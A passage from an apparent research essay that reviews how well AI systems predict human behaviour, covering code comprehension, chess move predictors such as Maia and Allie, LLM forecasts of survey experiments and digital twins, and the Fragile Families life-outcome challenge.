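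*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur on a more demanding task, reading computer code. The tests used nine published studies in which people read short pieces of code and, depending on the study, worked out what the program would print, looked for syntax errors, filled in gaps, or rated how readable the code was. Centaur had no training on such tasks. It still predicted the responses better than Llama without the extra training, with an overall log loss of 1.63 against 1.85, and did significantly better in seven of the nine studies.

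This is some evidence that what Centaur learned from simpler experiments carries over to programmers. But by the paper's counts, about half of the responses were readability ratings, which do not require working out what the code does, so the average gives limited weight to the harder tasks. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, so their results do not show how close it came to the noise ceiling either.

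They also removed parts of the text to see what the predictions depended on. In five studies, where people mostly had to write down a program's output or fill in gaps, both models did much worse without the code. In the other four, where people mostly gave ratings or answered yes or no, removing the code made relatively little difference. In one of those four, every response was yes or no, and Centaur scored 0.46 and Llama 0.62, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. Centaur did nearly as well in that study without the code, so its advantage there cannot depend much on understanding the code. It could have come from learning how a participant tends to answer, or which answer is more common.

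Centaur's advantage over Llama was least reliable on code designed to mislead. Three of the nine studies used "atoms of confusion", patterns that are valid code but that people often misread. To predict a wrong answer, a system has to follow the code and also predict how people will misread it. Llama made better use of the code than Centaur in all three studies. It slightly beat Centaur in one of them (1.56 to 1.62, where lower is better), and another showed no significant difference.

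Both models had their highest losses in the three studies with longer written answers, above 4 in each. A loss of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2 per cent for what the person wrote. Part of the reason is that the loss for a written answer adds up the losses for all its parts, so even an excellent predictor scores worse on long answers than on a yes or no. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether Centaur could have produced sensible answers of its own. Lehmen and colleagues had also excluded tasks with lengthy free-text answers from the start, though these would have been the most similar to predicting a mathematician's proof.

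## Chess programs trained to predict human moves

In chess, researchers can measure both how well a program predicts people's moves and how well it plays. Psychology experiments can measure how well a system predicts people's choices, but usually not how well it would do at the same task. A chess player's *rating* rises with wins and falls with losses, and a program can earn a rating on the same scale by playing the moves it predicts a human would make. On Lichess, the free website that supplies the games for most of this research, ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly three games in four.

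Lichess also keeps a public record of the games, including every position and move. Computers have played better than any person for about twenty years, so if a program fails to predict human moves, the cause need not be a lack of chess ability.

### Maia and the weakened engines

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, to predict the next move a person would make. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The networks do not search through possible continuations before predicting a move.

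The test measured how often a network's most probable move was the one the person played. It left out opening moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. At their best, the networks matched between 51 and 53 per cent of moves. Each was most accurate for players close in skill to those whose games it had learned from.

Chess sites already had another way to imitate weaker players, which was to take an *engine*, a program built to play as well as possible, and limit how far ahead it could look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested fifteen such versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. These matched only 33 to 41 per cent of human moves, and they predicted strong players better than weak ones. The version that looked furthest ahead was among the best predictors at almost every level, although it played far better than those players.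 Weakening an engine until it loses to beginners therefore does not make it repeat beginners' mistakes. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46 per cent of moves.

### More accurate predictors

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. This raised average accuracy on the paper's test from 51.4 to 53.3 per cent. The separate networks were also inconsistent. They might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and even better players would find it again. With the single network, the predicted probability of the right move rose steadily with rating in 27 per cent of sampled positions, compared with 1 per cent for the separate networks.

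*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a system that treats a game as a text whose words are moves. Allie correctly predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves on a test where Maia predicted 51.6 per cent. It also predicts how long a person will think (with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual times) and when they will resign.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the third Maia, which reached 57.1 per cent on the same test. A version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4 per cent. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, had scored 53.7 per cent. OpenAI had not designed GPT-3.5 for chess, but the comparison shows that a small network with no other abilities can predict chess players' moves better than a much broader system.

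An accuracy of 57 per cent may be closer to the highest achievable score than it sounds, because players of equal rating often choose different moves in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual accuracy score for ignoring this variation. The highest achievable score is hard to measure directly, since most positions in the middle of a game occur only once even in very large collections of games.

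Some of the remaining error comes from missing information. The Maia networks do not take the clock as an input, and their training data leaves out moves made once a player is short of time. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks, one with the clock and recent thinking times as inputs and one without. The added inputs improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points overall, but by 2.5 points when players had less than 5 per cent of their time left.

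In those rushed positions, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the network with the clock on 11.4 per cent, and the network without it on 9.5 per cent. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network with the clock a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent. The network without the clock played too well to be a good predictor. It lacked information about the time remaining, and greater chess skill would have made its error worse.

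Other researchers have modelled individual players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that further training on one person's games improved the original Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games per player. A later system, Maia4All, can adapt to a player from as few as 20 games. Carlson's own method describes each player with 32 numbers. It reduced log loss by only 0.4 per cent for players rated above 2500, and by 1.4 per cent for those rated 1000 to 1250, who see more moves as reasonable. A shortage of games, which would hamper any imitation of Yudkowsky's Go master Shusaku, is therefore less of an obstacle when a program can first learn from millions of other people's games.

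### How strong the predictors are

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested how well the predictors play by putting Maia and several versions of Allie on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. For each game, the researchers used the Maia network closest to the opponent's rating and set Allie to imitate a player of the opponent's level. The table shows the programs' performance ratings.

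| | Moves matched | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search where people think longer | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

Against players rated below about 2100, the programs without search were roughly an even match. This supports the supply claim within chess, because playing Allie's predicted moves produced a player of about the right strength even though nobody had built a goal of winning into its choice of moves.

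Without search, Allie matches the strength of stronger players less closely. When set to imitate a 2500-rated player, it played more than 350 points below that level, and it scored only 11 per cent against opponents rated above 2400. This gap cannot be seen in the accuracy figures. The two versions with search matched the same share of moves, but one performed 210 points better than the other against 2500-rated players. These accuracies are averages over players of all levels, so the two versions may still differ in how often they match the strongest players' moves.

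Even for one group of players, accuracy per move is a poor measure of playing strength, because occasional errors accumulate over a game as they do over a long proof. One extra blunder in every hundred moves lowers a predictor's accuracy by at most one percentage point, but about a third of its 40-move games will contain at least one such blunder (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33), which is often enough to lose against a strong opponent.

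### Whether predicting strong players takes search

Search can make a chess program better or worse at predicting human moves, depending on how the program searches. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that adding a small amount of search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search method that penalises departures from the moves to which a human-imitating network assigns high probability. In chess and Go, this method predicted human moves more accurately than the network alone did, and won more than 85 per cent of its games against that network.

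Search improved Allie's predictions only for players rated 2300 or higher. The third Maia then beat Allie's best accuracy without any search, and its lead was larger for stronger players. So a better network can make up for at least some of the benefit of search. The third Maia's network may even have learned to look ahead internally. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this in a network from the Leela project, though that network had learned to play well rather than to predict people.

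Carlson's experiment isolates the effect of search on predicting the moves of the strongest players. His program takes the 16 moves that the third Maia rates most probable, adds Stockfish's evaluation of each, and uses a small network to adjust the probabilities. He trained two versions on the same games, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900, 5.1 per cent for those rated 2900 to 3000, and 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. Without them, the extra network and training improved on Maia by only about 0.5 per cent. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia rated most probable was a tactical mistake that the human player avoided.

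Cheating could produce the same pattern, because players who secretly use an engine will play the moves it recommends. Carlson found that most of the data above 3000 came from openly declared engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. He removed these, but some cheats may have escaped detection. His results for Go make cheating a less likely explanation. Search improved predictions of professional Go games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo, by 1.8 per cent, but made almost no difference for strong amateurs.

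Search helps current networks predict the moves of the very best players, but a larger network trained on more elite games might not need it. Carlson had no Stockfish evaluations for blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, by players rated below 2800. So nobody yet knows whether search would improve the third Maia's blitz predictions for players rated between 2300 and 2800, a range in which it had helped Allie.

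### Playing better than the training data

A predictor can also become stronger than the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They then varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a program chooses among its predictions. At temperature 1, the program plays each move as often as it predicts people would. At lower temperatures it plays the most likely moves more often, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely one.

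At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its training data.

Choosing the most probable move works like a vote in which the most common choice wins. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60 per cent divide evenly among six different mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake 0.1. At temperature 1, it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players do. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move almost every time, even though most of the players chose a mistake.

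Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that temperature 1 cannot produce this improvement in their simplified model, where every player contributes equally and faces the same positions. At that temperature, a perfect predictor plays as if it had picked a player at random and copied their move. Its average result equals the average of the players' results, so it cannot beat the best of them. Lower temperatures improve on the players only if the players' errors are varied enough to cancel out. If the 60 per cent in the example had all made the same mistake, the program would make it every time.

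The third network may not have improved because, in common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 were less varied than those of the two weaker groups. With only three data sets to compare, this evidence is suggestive at best. However, the explanation fits the finding that most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

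Allie's results show how much removing errors can improve play. In another test, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues set it to imitate a 2500-rated player and always play its most probable move. Against 2500-rated opponents it performed at 2260, compared with 2136 when it drew moves at random from its predictions and 2528 when it used search. Averaging can remove players' individual slips, but apparently it could not replace the calculation that players at this level do.

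The supply claim therefore needs a small amendment. A user who takes the most probable answer from a predictor of many people may get better work than any of them would usually do. The same can happen with a predictor of one person, if her errors are random and her most frequent answer is right. Taking the most probable answer would not help with a problem that nearly everyone gets wrong in the same way. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

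### What chess leaves open

The engines' poor scores show that skill at a task is not enough to predict accurately what people doing it will do. Even for the strongest group in the Maia-2 test, players rated above 2000, Stockfish matched at most 45 per cent of moves, while Maia-2 matched 54 per cent. But the test counts the engine's own choice as its prediction, and Stockfish was not designed to consider what a person would do. A general AI system could combine chess skill with knowledge of people. Carlson's program does this in a small way, since it needs both Maia's list of plausible moves and Stockfish's evaluation of them. Stockfish's score therefore does not show that a highly intelligent system would predict people badly.

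Maia's success is also weak evidence against the claim that predicting everything people do requires general intelligence. Maia predicts chess players' moves without general intelligence, but chess engines had long played well without it too. A predictor needs at most the abilities that people use in the task, so a narrow program was always likely to be enough for chess. Predicting everything people do would include predicting work that no narrow program can yet do as well as people can.

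In chess, as in most laboratory tasks, the predictor has a list of options, which here are the legal moves. Even for players rated above 3000, the move played was among Maia's 16 most probable in 99.7 per cent of Carlson's positions. There is no list of options for the next step of a mathematician's proof. The chess predictor also receives the actual new position after every move, so it has to predict only one move at a time.

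Most of the data also come from fast games. In Dziwniel and Lu's test set, players with plenty of time left thought for an average of 4.5 seconds per move. Taylor's argument that a predictor must plan as well as the person it predicts is strongest for people who think for days. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues point out that slow games are scarce online, which makes it harder to train a predictor on the moves people think about longest.

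## Predicting survey answers, social experiments and life outcomes

A system that predicts opinions, reactions to an argument or success at school has to cover much more of what people know and care about than one that predicts chess moves, because chess players all face the same kind of decision. But it usually needs far less detail than predicting the words of a proof requires.

A predictor's errors can have three causes. Suppose it wrongly predicts that a woman will oppose a local tax. It may have lacked *information about her*, such as that her daughter goes to the school the tax would pay for. It may have had that information but made a mistake in *reasoning* from it. Or she may have been undecided and would have answered differently a week later, which for any practical predictor is *chance*.

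Of these, only failures of reasoning bear directly on whether predicting people takes general intelligence. Researchers can look for them by giving the same information to a more capable predictor. They can check for missing information by giving the same predictor more information about the person, and estimate the effect of chance by asking the person the same question twice.

### The average effects of experiments

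In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different things to read and compare their answers. Half the participants might read an argument for a carbon tax before saying whether they support one. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the *treatment effect*. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could predict such effects. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

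According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, a report on the study in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received the design of each experiment, the answer scales, and profiles of fictional participants that gave their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. It generated an answer for each participant. The researchers then compared the groups' average answers, as they would with real participants.

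The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have been recalling results.

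A correlation measures whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, but not whether the predictions are the right size. If three arguments raise support for a tax by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every prediction is double the real effect. taz reports that GPT-4 similarly overstated effects about twofold, and that human forecasters exaggerate too. GPT-4's correlations were also lower on a second collection of 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

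Predicting an average takes little information about any one person, because chance differences between people largely cancel out in a big sample. It mostly takes knowledge of how people tend to react, and a more capable model can do much better at this. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues had two models forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the older model. This was a single study, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but GPT-3.5 evidently failed because it lacked the ability.

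Field experiments measure what people do in everyday settings, such as whether they pay a bill on time after a reminder. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report that a language model predicted the results of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics research, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

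### Opinion polls

A poll is harder to predict than an experiment in one respect. If a model overstates everyone's support for a carbon tax by 12 points, its poll prediction will be 12 points too high, but the error cancels in an experiment, where a researcher subtracts one group's average from another's.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested this with *digital twins*, language models that are each given detailed information about one real person and told to answer as that person would. Pew, an American polling organisation, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to make twins of the people who had answered three of its surveys in early 2026. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) gives the sample sizes as 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981.

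Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of them. The average error rose to 16 points for Republicans and 15 for Black respondents. The twins' answers gave President Trump an approval rating of 46 per cent, when the real figure was 34. Only 3 per cent of the twins' answers reported hearing a lot about data centres, compared with 25 per cent of real respondents' answers.

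Missing information probably explains some of this, since a model may know little about events after its training ended. But Pew also found that the twins agreed with one another far more than Americans do. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 98 per cent of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two, compared with 42 per cent of Americans.

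Twins can agree with each other too often even when the model's probabilities are right. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a given profile would pick a particular answer. If every twin with that profile gives its most probable answer, all of them pick that one. Chess programs played better when they always chose the most probable move, but doing the same in a simulated population removes the minority answers.

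This can't be the whole explanation, because on some questions the twins rarely gave the answer most common among real people. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump, 40 per cent of Americans chose "not at all well", making it the most common answer, but only 3 per cent of the twins did.

Pew also ran one of the surveys with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each model came within five points of the real result, and the two lists are largely different. So one model could get a question right that the other, with the same information, got wrong. This could mean that better use of the information would remove some errors, but it could also be luck, since two models with large errors would each be right on a few questions by chance.

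### Individuals and their own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict how individual people would answer. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

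The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers never gave the model the person's answer to the question it had to predict, and they removed survey questions too similar to ones in the interview.

| Method of prediction | Answers matched |
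|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Because people are not fully consistent, Park and colleagues used the last row as their benchmark. The 2024 version became known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this meant 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency, and demographic facts alone reached about 70 per cent on the same measure.

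Dividing a predictor's accuracy by participants' consistency makes it look better than it is if readers don't know what a simple rule would score. With the current figures, giving everyone the most common answer scores 59.3/79.5, or 75 per cent. A stricter measure subtracts that rule's accuracy from both the predictor's accuracy and the participants' consistency before dividing, similar to the completeness scores for theories of how people value lotteries. On this measure, Claude with the interview and surveys scores (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two thirds.

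A person's consistency is not a true noise ceiling either, because a predictor can exceed it. Suppose a man choosing between two answers picks A with probability 0.8 each time he is asked. He gives the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a predictor that always picks A is right with probability 0.8. If every question had two options and everyone were equally torn about each of them, a consistency of 79.5 per cent would imply a ceiling of about 88 per cent. The real questions are more varied, but chance probably accounts for less of Claude's error than the table suggests.

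Missing information clearly accounts for much of the error. The same model gained 12 points when it received interviews and survey answers in addition to demographic facts. Some of this gain came from something close to looking up answers, since the interviews contain explicit answers to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they contain only indirect evidence. For example, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school may be a full-time student, in which case she probably has no job and so no supervisor at work. Additional interview material also brought diminishing gains. Removing a random 80 per cent of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

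General ability seems to have mattered less, at least for questions that other people had already answered. Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, a standard statistical method that repeatedly splits people into groups by their answers. The trees used no interviews or general knowledge, but were trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted. They scored 72.6 per cent, about the same as Claude. A 27-billion-parameter language model trained on other participants' interviews and answers did best, at 75.2 per cent. Claude's advantage is that it needs no such answers, so it can attempt a question that nobody has asked before.

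The results were different for the economic games, in one of which a participant decides how much of a sum of money to share with somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and surveys, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21, with a correlation of 0.90, so random variation in their choices is not the main reason for the errors. The simulated people's choices were closer than real people's to those that earn the most money.

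Claude could work out the profitable choice, but it assumed too often that the participant would make it, so too little reasoning seems an unlikely cause of the error. Errors of reasoning in the sense used here therefore include misjudging how someone else thinks, and a cleverer system would not necessarily make fewer of them. Interviews may also be the wrong kind of information, since what people say about their values only imperfectly predicts what they do with money.

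Several of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the study afterwards. It therefore helps that another group has tested the same idea with different data.

### Digital twins in new studies

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public data set of over 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions in four waves. Their answers were used to build "digital twins", which are language models given one person's answers and asked to predict that person's responses to other questions. In early tests on questions held back from the twins, accuracy was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions twice. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people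 back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or what they thought of hiring by algorithm. In total, 1,784 people took part, most in several studies. Each twin in these studies was GPT-4.1 given one person's earlier answers, around 128,000 characters of text.

Here accuracy means 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. If a twin predicts 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person answers 5, the twin scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

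| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without GPT-4.1 | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Using hundreds of answers about a person improved accuracy by 0.014 over using no information about them, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over using only their demographic facts. The twins ranked people slightly better with the full data, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. For estimating a group's average answer, the twins were about as useful as a survey of ten people.

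This result seems much worse than Park's partly because of how the scores were calculated. Random answers score 0.629 on this scale, which leaves little room for any method to do much better. The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's earlier figures compare one person's answers across questions, while their own compare different people's answers to one question. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that friends matter and disagrees that stealing is fine. A model that gives these same answers for everybody will correlate well with each person across the questions, even though it can't tell any two people apart.

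The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Opinions on the General Social Survey tend to be correlated, so someone's views on religion and abortion help predict her view of prayer in schools, but they are much less useful for predicting whether she would share a particular article. Peng and colleagues deliberately used many new studies, which also made it less likely that the model had read about the results. The twins in these studies may therefore have had little relevant information, despite having plenty about each person.

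Park and colleagues repeated some of Peng's tests on their own data. With only demographic facts about a person, their simulations matched a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and the actual person 61 per cent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, they matched the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and the actual person 73 per cent. So twins can capture what is particular to a person if the information is close enough to the question. Nobody has yet shown that they can do this for behaviour in general, which the supply claim would require.

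Peng's twins were too rational as well. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer correctly when the real participants did not. They showed a strong *default effect*, the tendency to keep whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment that psychologists have often described, but not in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. The model had apparently learned what people do in the classic experiment without learning to apply it elsewhere.

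### Whether more capable models predict people better

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 45 language models in *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 data sets of people's choices, opinions, judgements and answers to factual questions. A model has to predict how a group's answers divide among the options. Its error is the *total variation distance* (TVD), the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the prediction to match reality. The score compares this with an even guess:

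score = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of an even guess)

If 80 per cent of people choose yes and 20 per cent no, an even guess has a TVD of 0.30. A model that predicts 70 and 30 has a TVD of 0.10 and scores 67. (To avoid dividing by zero when people really do split evenly, Hu and colleagues use the average error of even guesses over the whole data set.)

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, which means it removed about two fifths of the error of an even guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even guess. Within each family of models, scores generally rose with size, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubled.

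Across models, the scores correlated at 0.939 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. On its own, this is good evidence that general ability helps in predicting people. But extra reasoning before answering did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, at 39.46. This would make sense if larger models predict people better mostly because they know more about people. Survey respondents also usually give their opinions without thinking for long, so a predictor may have little thinking to reproduce.

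Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree, but made them worse where opinion is divided.

All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. Since then, language models have become far more capable at mathematics and programming, but the few studies that include newer models do not show a comparable gain in predicting people. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, their twins did not improve. Twins built on Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than those built on GPT.

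The two versions of Park's study allow only a rough comparison over a longer period, because the set of questions may have changed between them. With the interview, GPT-4o reached 85 per cent of the participants' own consistency, and Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 87 per cent (69.4/79.5). With only demographic facts, the figure rose from about 70 to 76 per cent. But with only those facts, GPT-4o's answers varied almost as much as real people's, while those of Opus 5.5 varied too little.

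The newer model also still exaggerates the effects of experiments. In Park's five experiments, Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 4.9. This figure is imprecise because there were so few experiments, and one of them had almost no effect on the real participants. Part of the exaggeration comes from the uniform answers. Researchers calculate effect sizes by dividing the difference between groups by the spread of answers, so the simulated answers' small spread makes the effects look larger.

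Results were similar for reactions to social media posts. The Brazilian magazine article *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, in Revista Bula, describes a September 2026 study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to 56 invented posts. The models were right 70.7 per cent of the time on average, whereas always choosing the most frequent reaction would have been right about 79.3 per cent of the time. The most accurate was a small model, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Fast, at 76.3 per cent, slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. Giving the models more detailed profiles of the participants hardly improved their accuracy.

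That baseline is a somewhat unfair comparison, since a rule that predicts nobody will share a post is often right but uninformative. In a second experiment, the models had to predict only likes and dislikes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 65.5 per cent on a measure that counts likes and dislikes equally and gives 50 per cent for guessing. They could predict individual reactions to some extent, but not very well.

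Newer models seem to do better on unfamiliar questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares how well Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and a small model that runs on a single graphics card or a laptop predict how groups of Europeans answer survey questions. On opinion surveys of the kind the small model had trained on, their errors were almost identical, with a total variation distance of 0.0608 for the small model, 0.0616 for Opus 5 and 0.0607 for Opus 5.5. On new questions, the error was 0.0468 for the small model, 0.0369 for Opus 5 and 0.0331 for Opus 5.5.

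As with the psychology experiments in Oh and Gobet's tests, a small system with the right data can match a much more capable one on familiar questions but does worse on new ones. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 by about 10 per cent on new questions, which may come from better general ability. But Opus 5.5 was slightly worse than Opus 5 at predicting which of two groups would agree more with a statement, with 80.9 per cent right compared with 82.9, and the small model beat both with 84.3.

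Training on varied data can also help a model predict the results of unfamiliar studies. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions were 26 per cent closer to the real distribution of answers than before this training, and 13 per cent closer than those of GPT-4o, a much more broadly capable model. This supports the suspicion that the small models in Oh and Gobet's tests did badly on new experiments partly because they had been trained on too few kinds of experiment. New social science experiments often resemble old ones, so it remains unclear how well this training would help with experiments of a very different kind.

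### Life outcomes

People can answer a survey as soon as they are asked, but predicting how a child will be doing at school in six years also requires allowing for everything that happens in between.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families. They had thousands of variables on more than 4,000 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. The outcomes included the child's school grades, *grit* (a measure of perseverance) and whether the household had suffered material hardship (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025). The teams' methods ranged from conventional statistics to the machine learning of the time.

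*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports that even the best predictions of life outcomes were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) comments that the winning model predicted little more than the average outcome.

Salganik and colleagues also found that the size of an error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. This pattern appears almost automatically when every prediction is close to the average, so it doesn't rule out that better reasoning would have helped. If the average grade is 2.9 and one boy's is 1.2, teams that predict 2.7, 2.9 and 3.0 will all be wrong by a similarly large amount, whatever the reason they did not foresee his difficulties.

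The causes of error can be written as a sum. Let Y be the boy's grade, X the survey data about him at age 9, and Z everything else that somebody could have found out about him at that time. Write f(X) for a team's prediction, m(X) for the best possible prediction from X, and m(X, Z) for the best possible prediction from X and Z together. The average squared error is then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(m(X) − f(X))²] + E[(m(X, Z) − m(X))²] + E[(Y − m(X, Z))²].

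The first term on the right is the error from using the data poorly, the second is the error from missing information, and the third is the error from chance, including events after the boy turns 9 that nobody could have foreseen.

The Challenge measured only the total. We can learn something about the first term by comparing many techniques, but the teams all had to learn from the same few thousand families, and may all have fallen short of m(X) for that reason. Suppose the data show that a boy's mother began training as a nurse when he was 8. If only five mothers in the sample did so, a statistical method can learn almost nothing from those cases. A person, or a language model with general knowledge, might expect the family's income to rise. So the Challenge does not rule out that a more generally intelligent predictor would have done better.

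To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, they combine the interviews with a well-known decomposition of prediction error, and conclude that researchers should expect unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Interviews can uncover things the survey missed, but once the outcome of a child's life is known, it is easy to find an event that seems to explain it and much harder to show that anyone would have predicted the outcome from that event beforehand.

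The Challenge also covered only six life outcomes, which is a small sample. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports on thousands of models trained for each of hundreds of outcomes, all using the same data source and evaluation method. These models also predicted poorly, so the Challenge's poor results were not peculiar to the six outcomes its organisers had picked. Like the Challenge's models, they learned from examples in the data, so the study leaves open how much general knowledge would help.

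Some of the difficulty lies in the outcomes. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that those in the Challenge were sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to estimate even how often such events happen. Park and colleagues measured the effect of chance by repeating their questions, but that is impossible here because each child goes through the years from 9 to 15 only once. Researchers could collect more information about each child and see how far the error falls, but any remaining error could still be due to something they had not thought to ask.

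As with the mathematician's work ten years ahead, a poor forecast of the boy's grades is therefore weak evidence about a predictor's intelligence.

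## Safety designs that replace a person with a prediction

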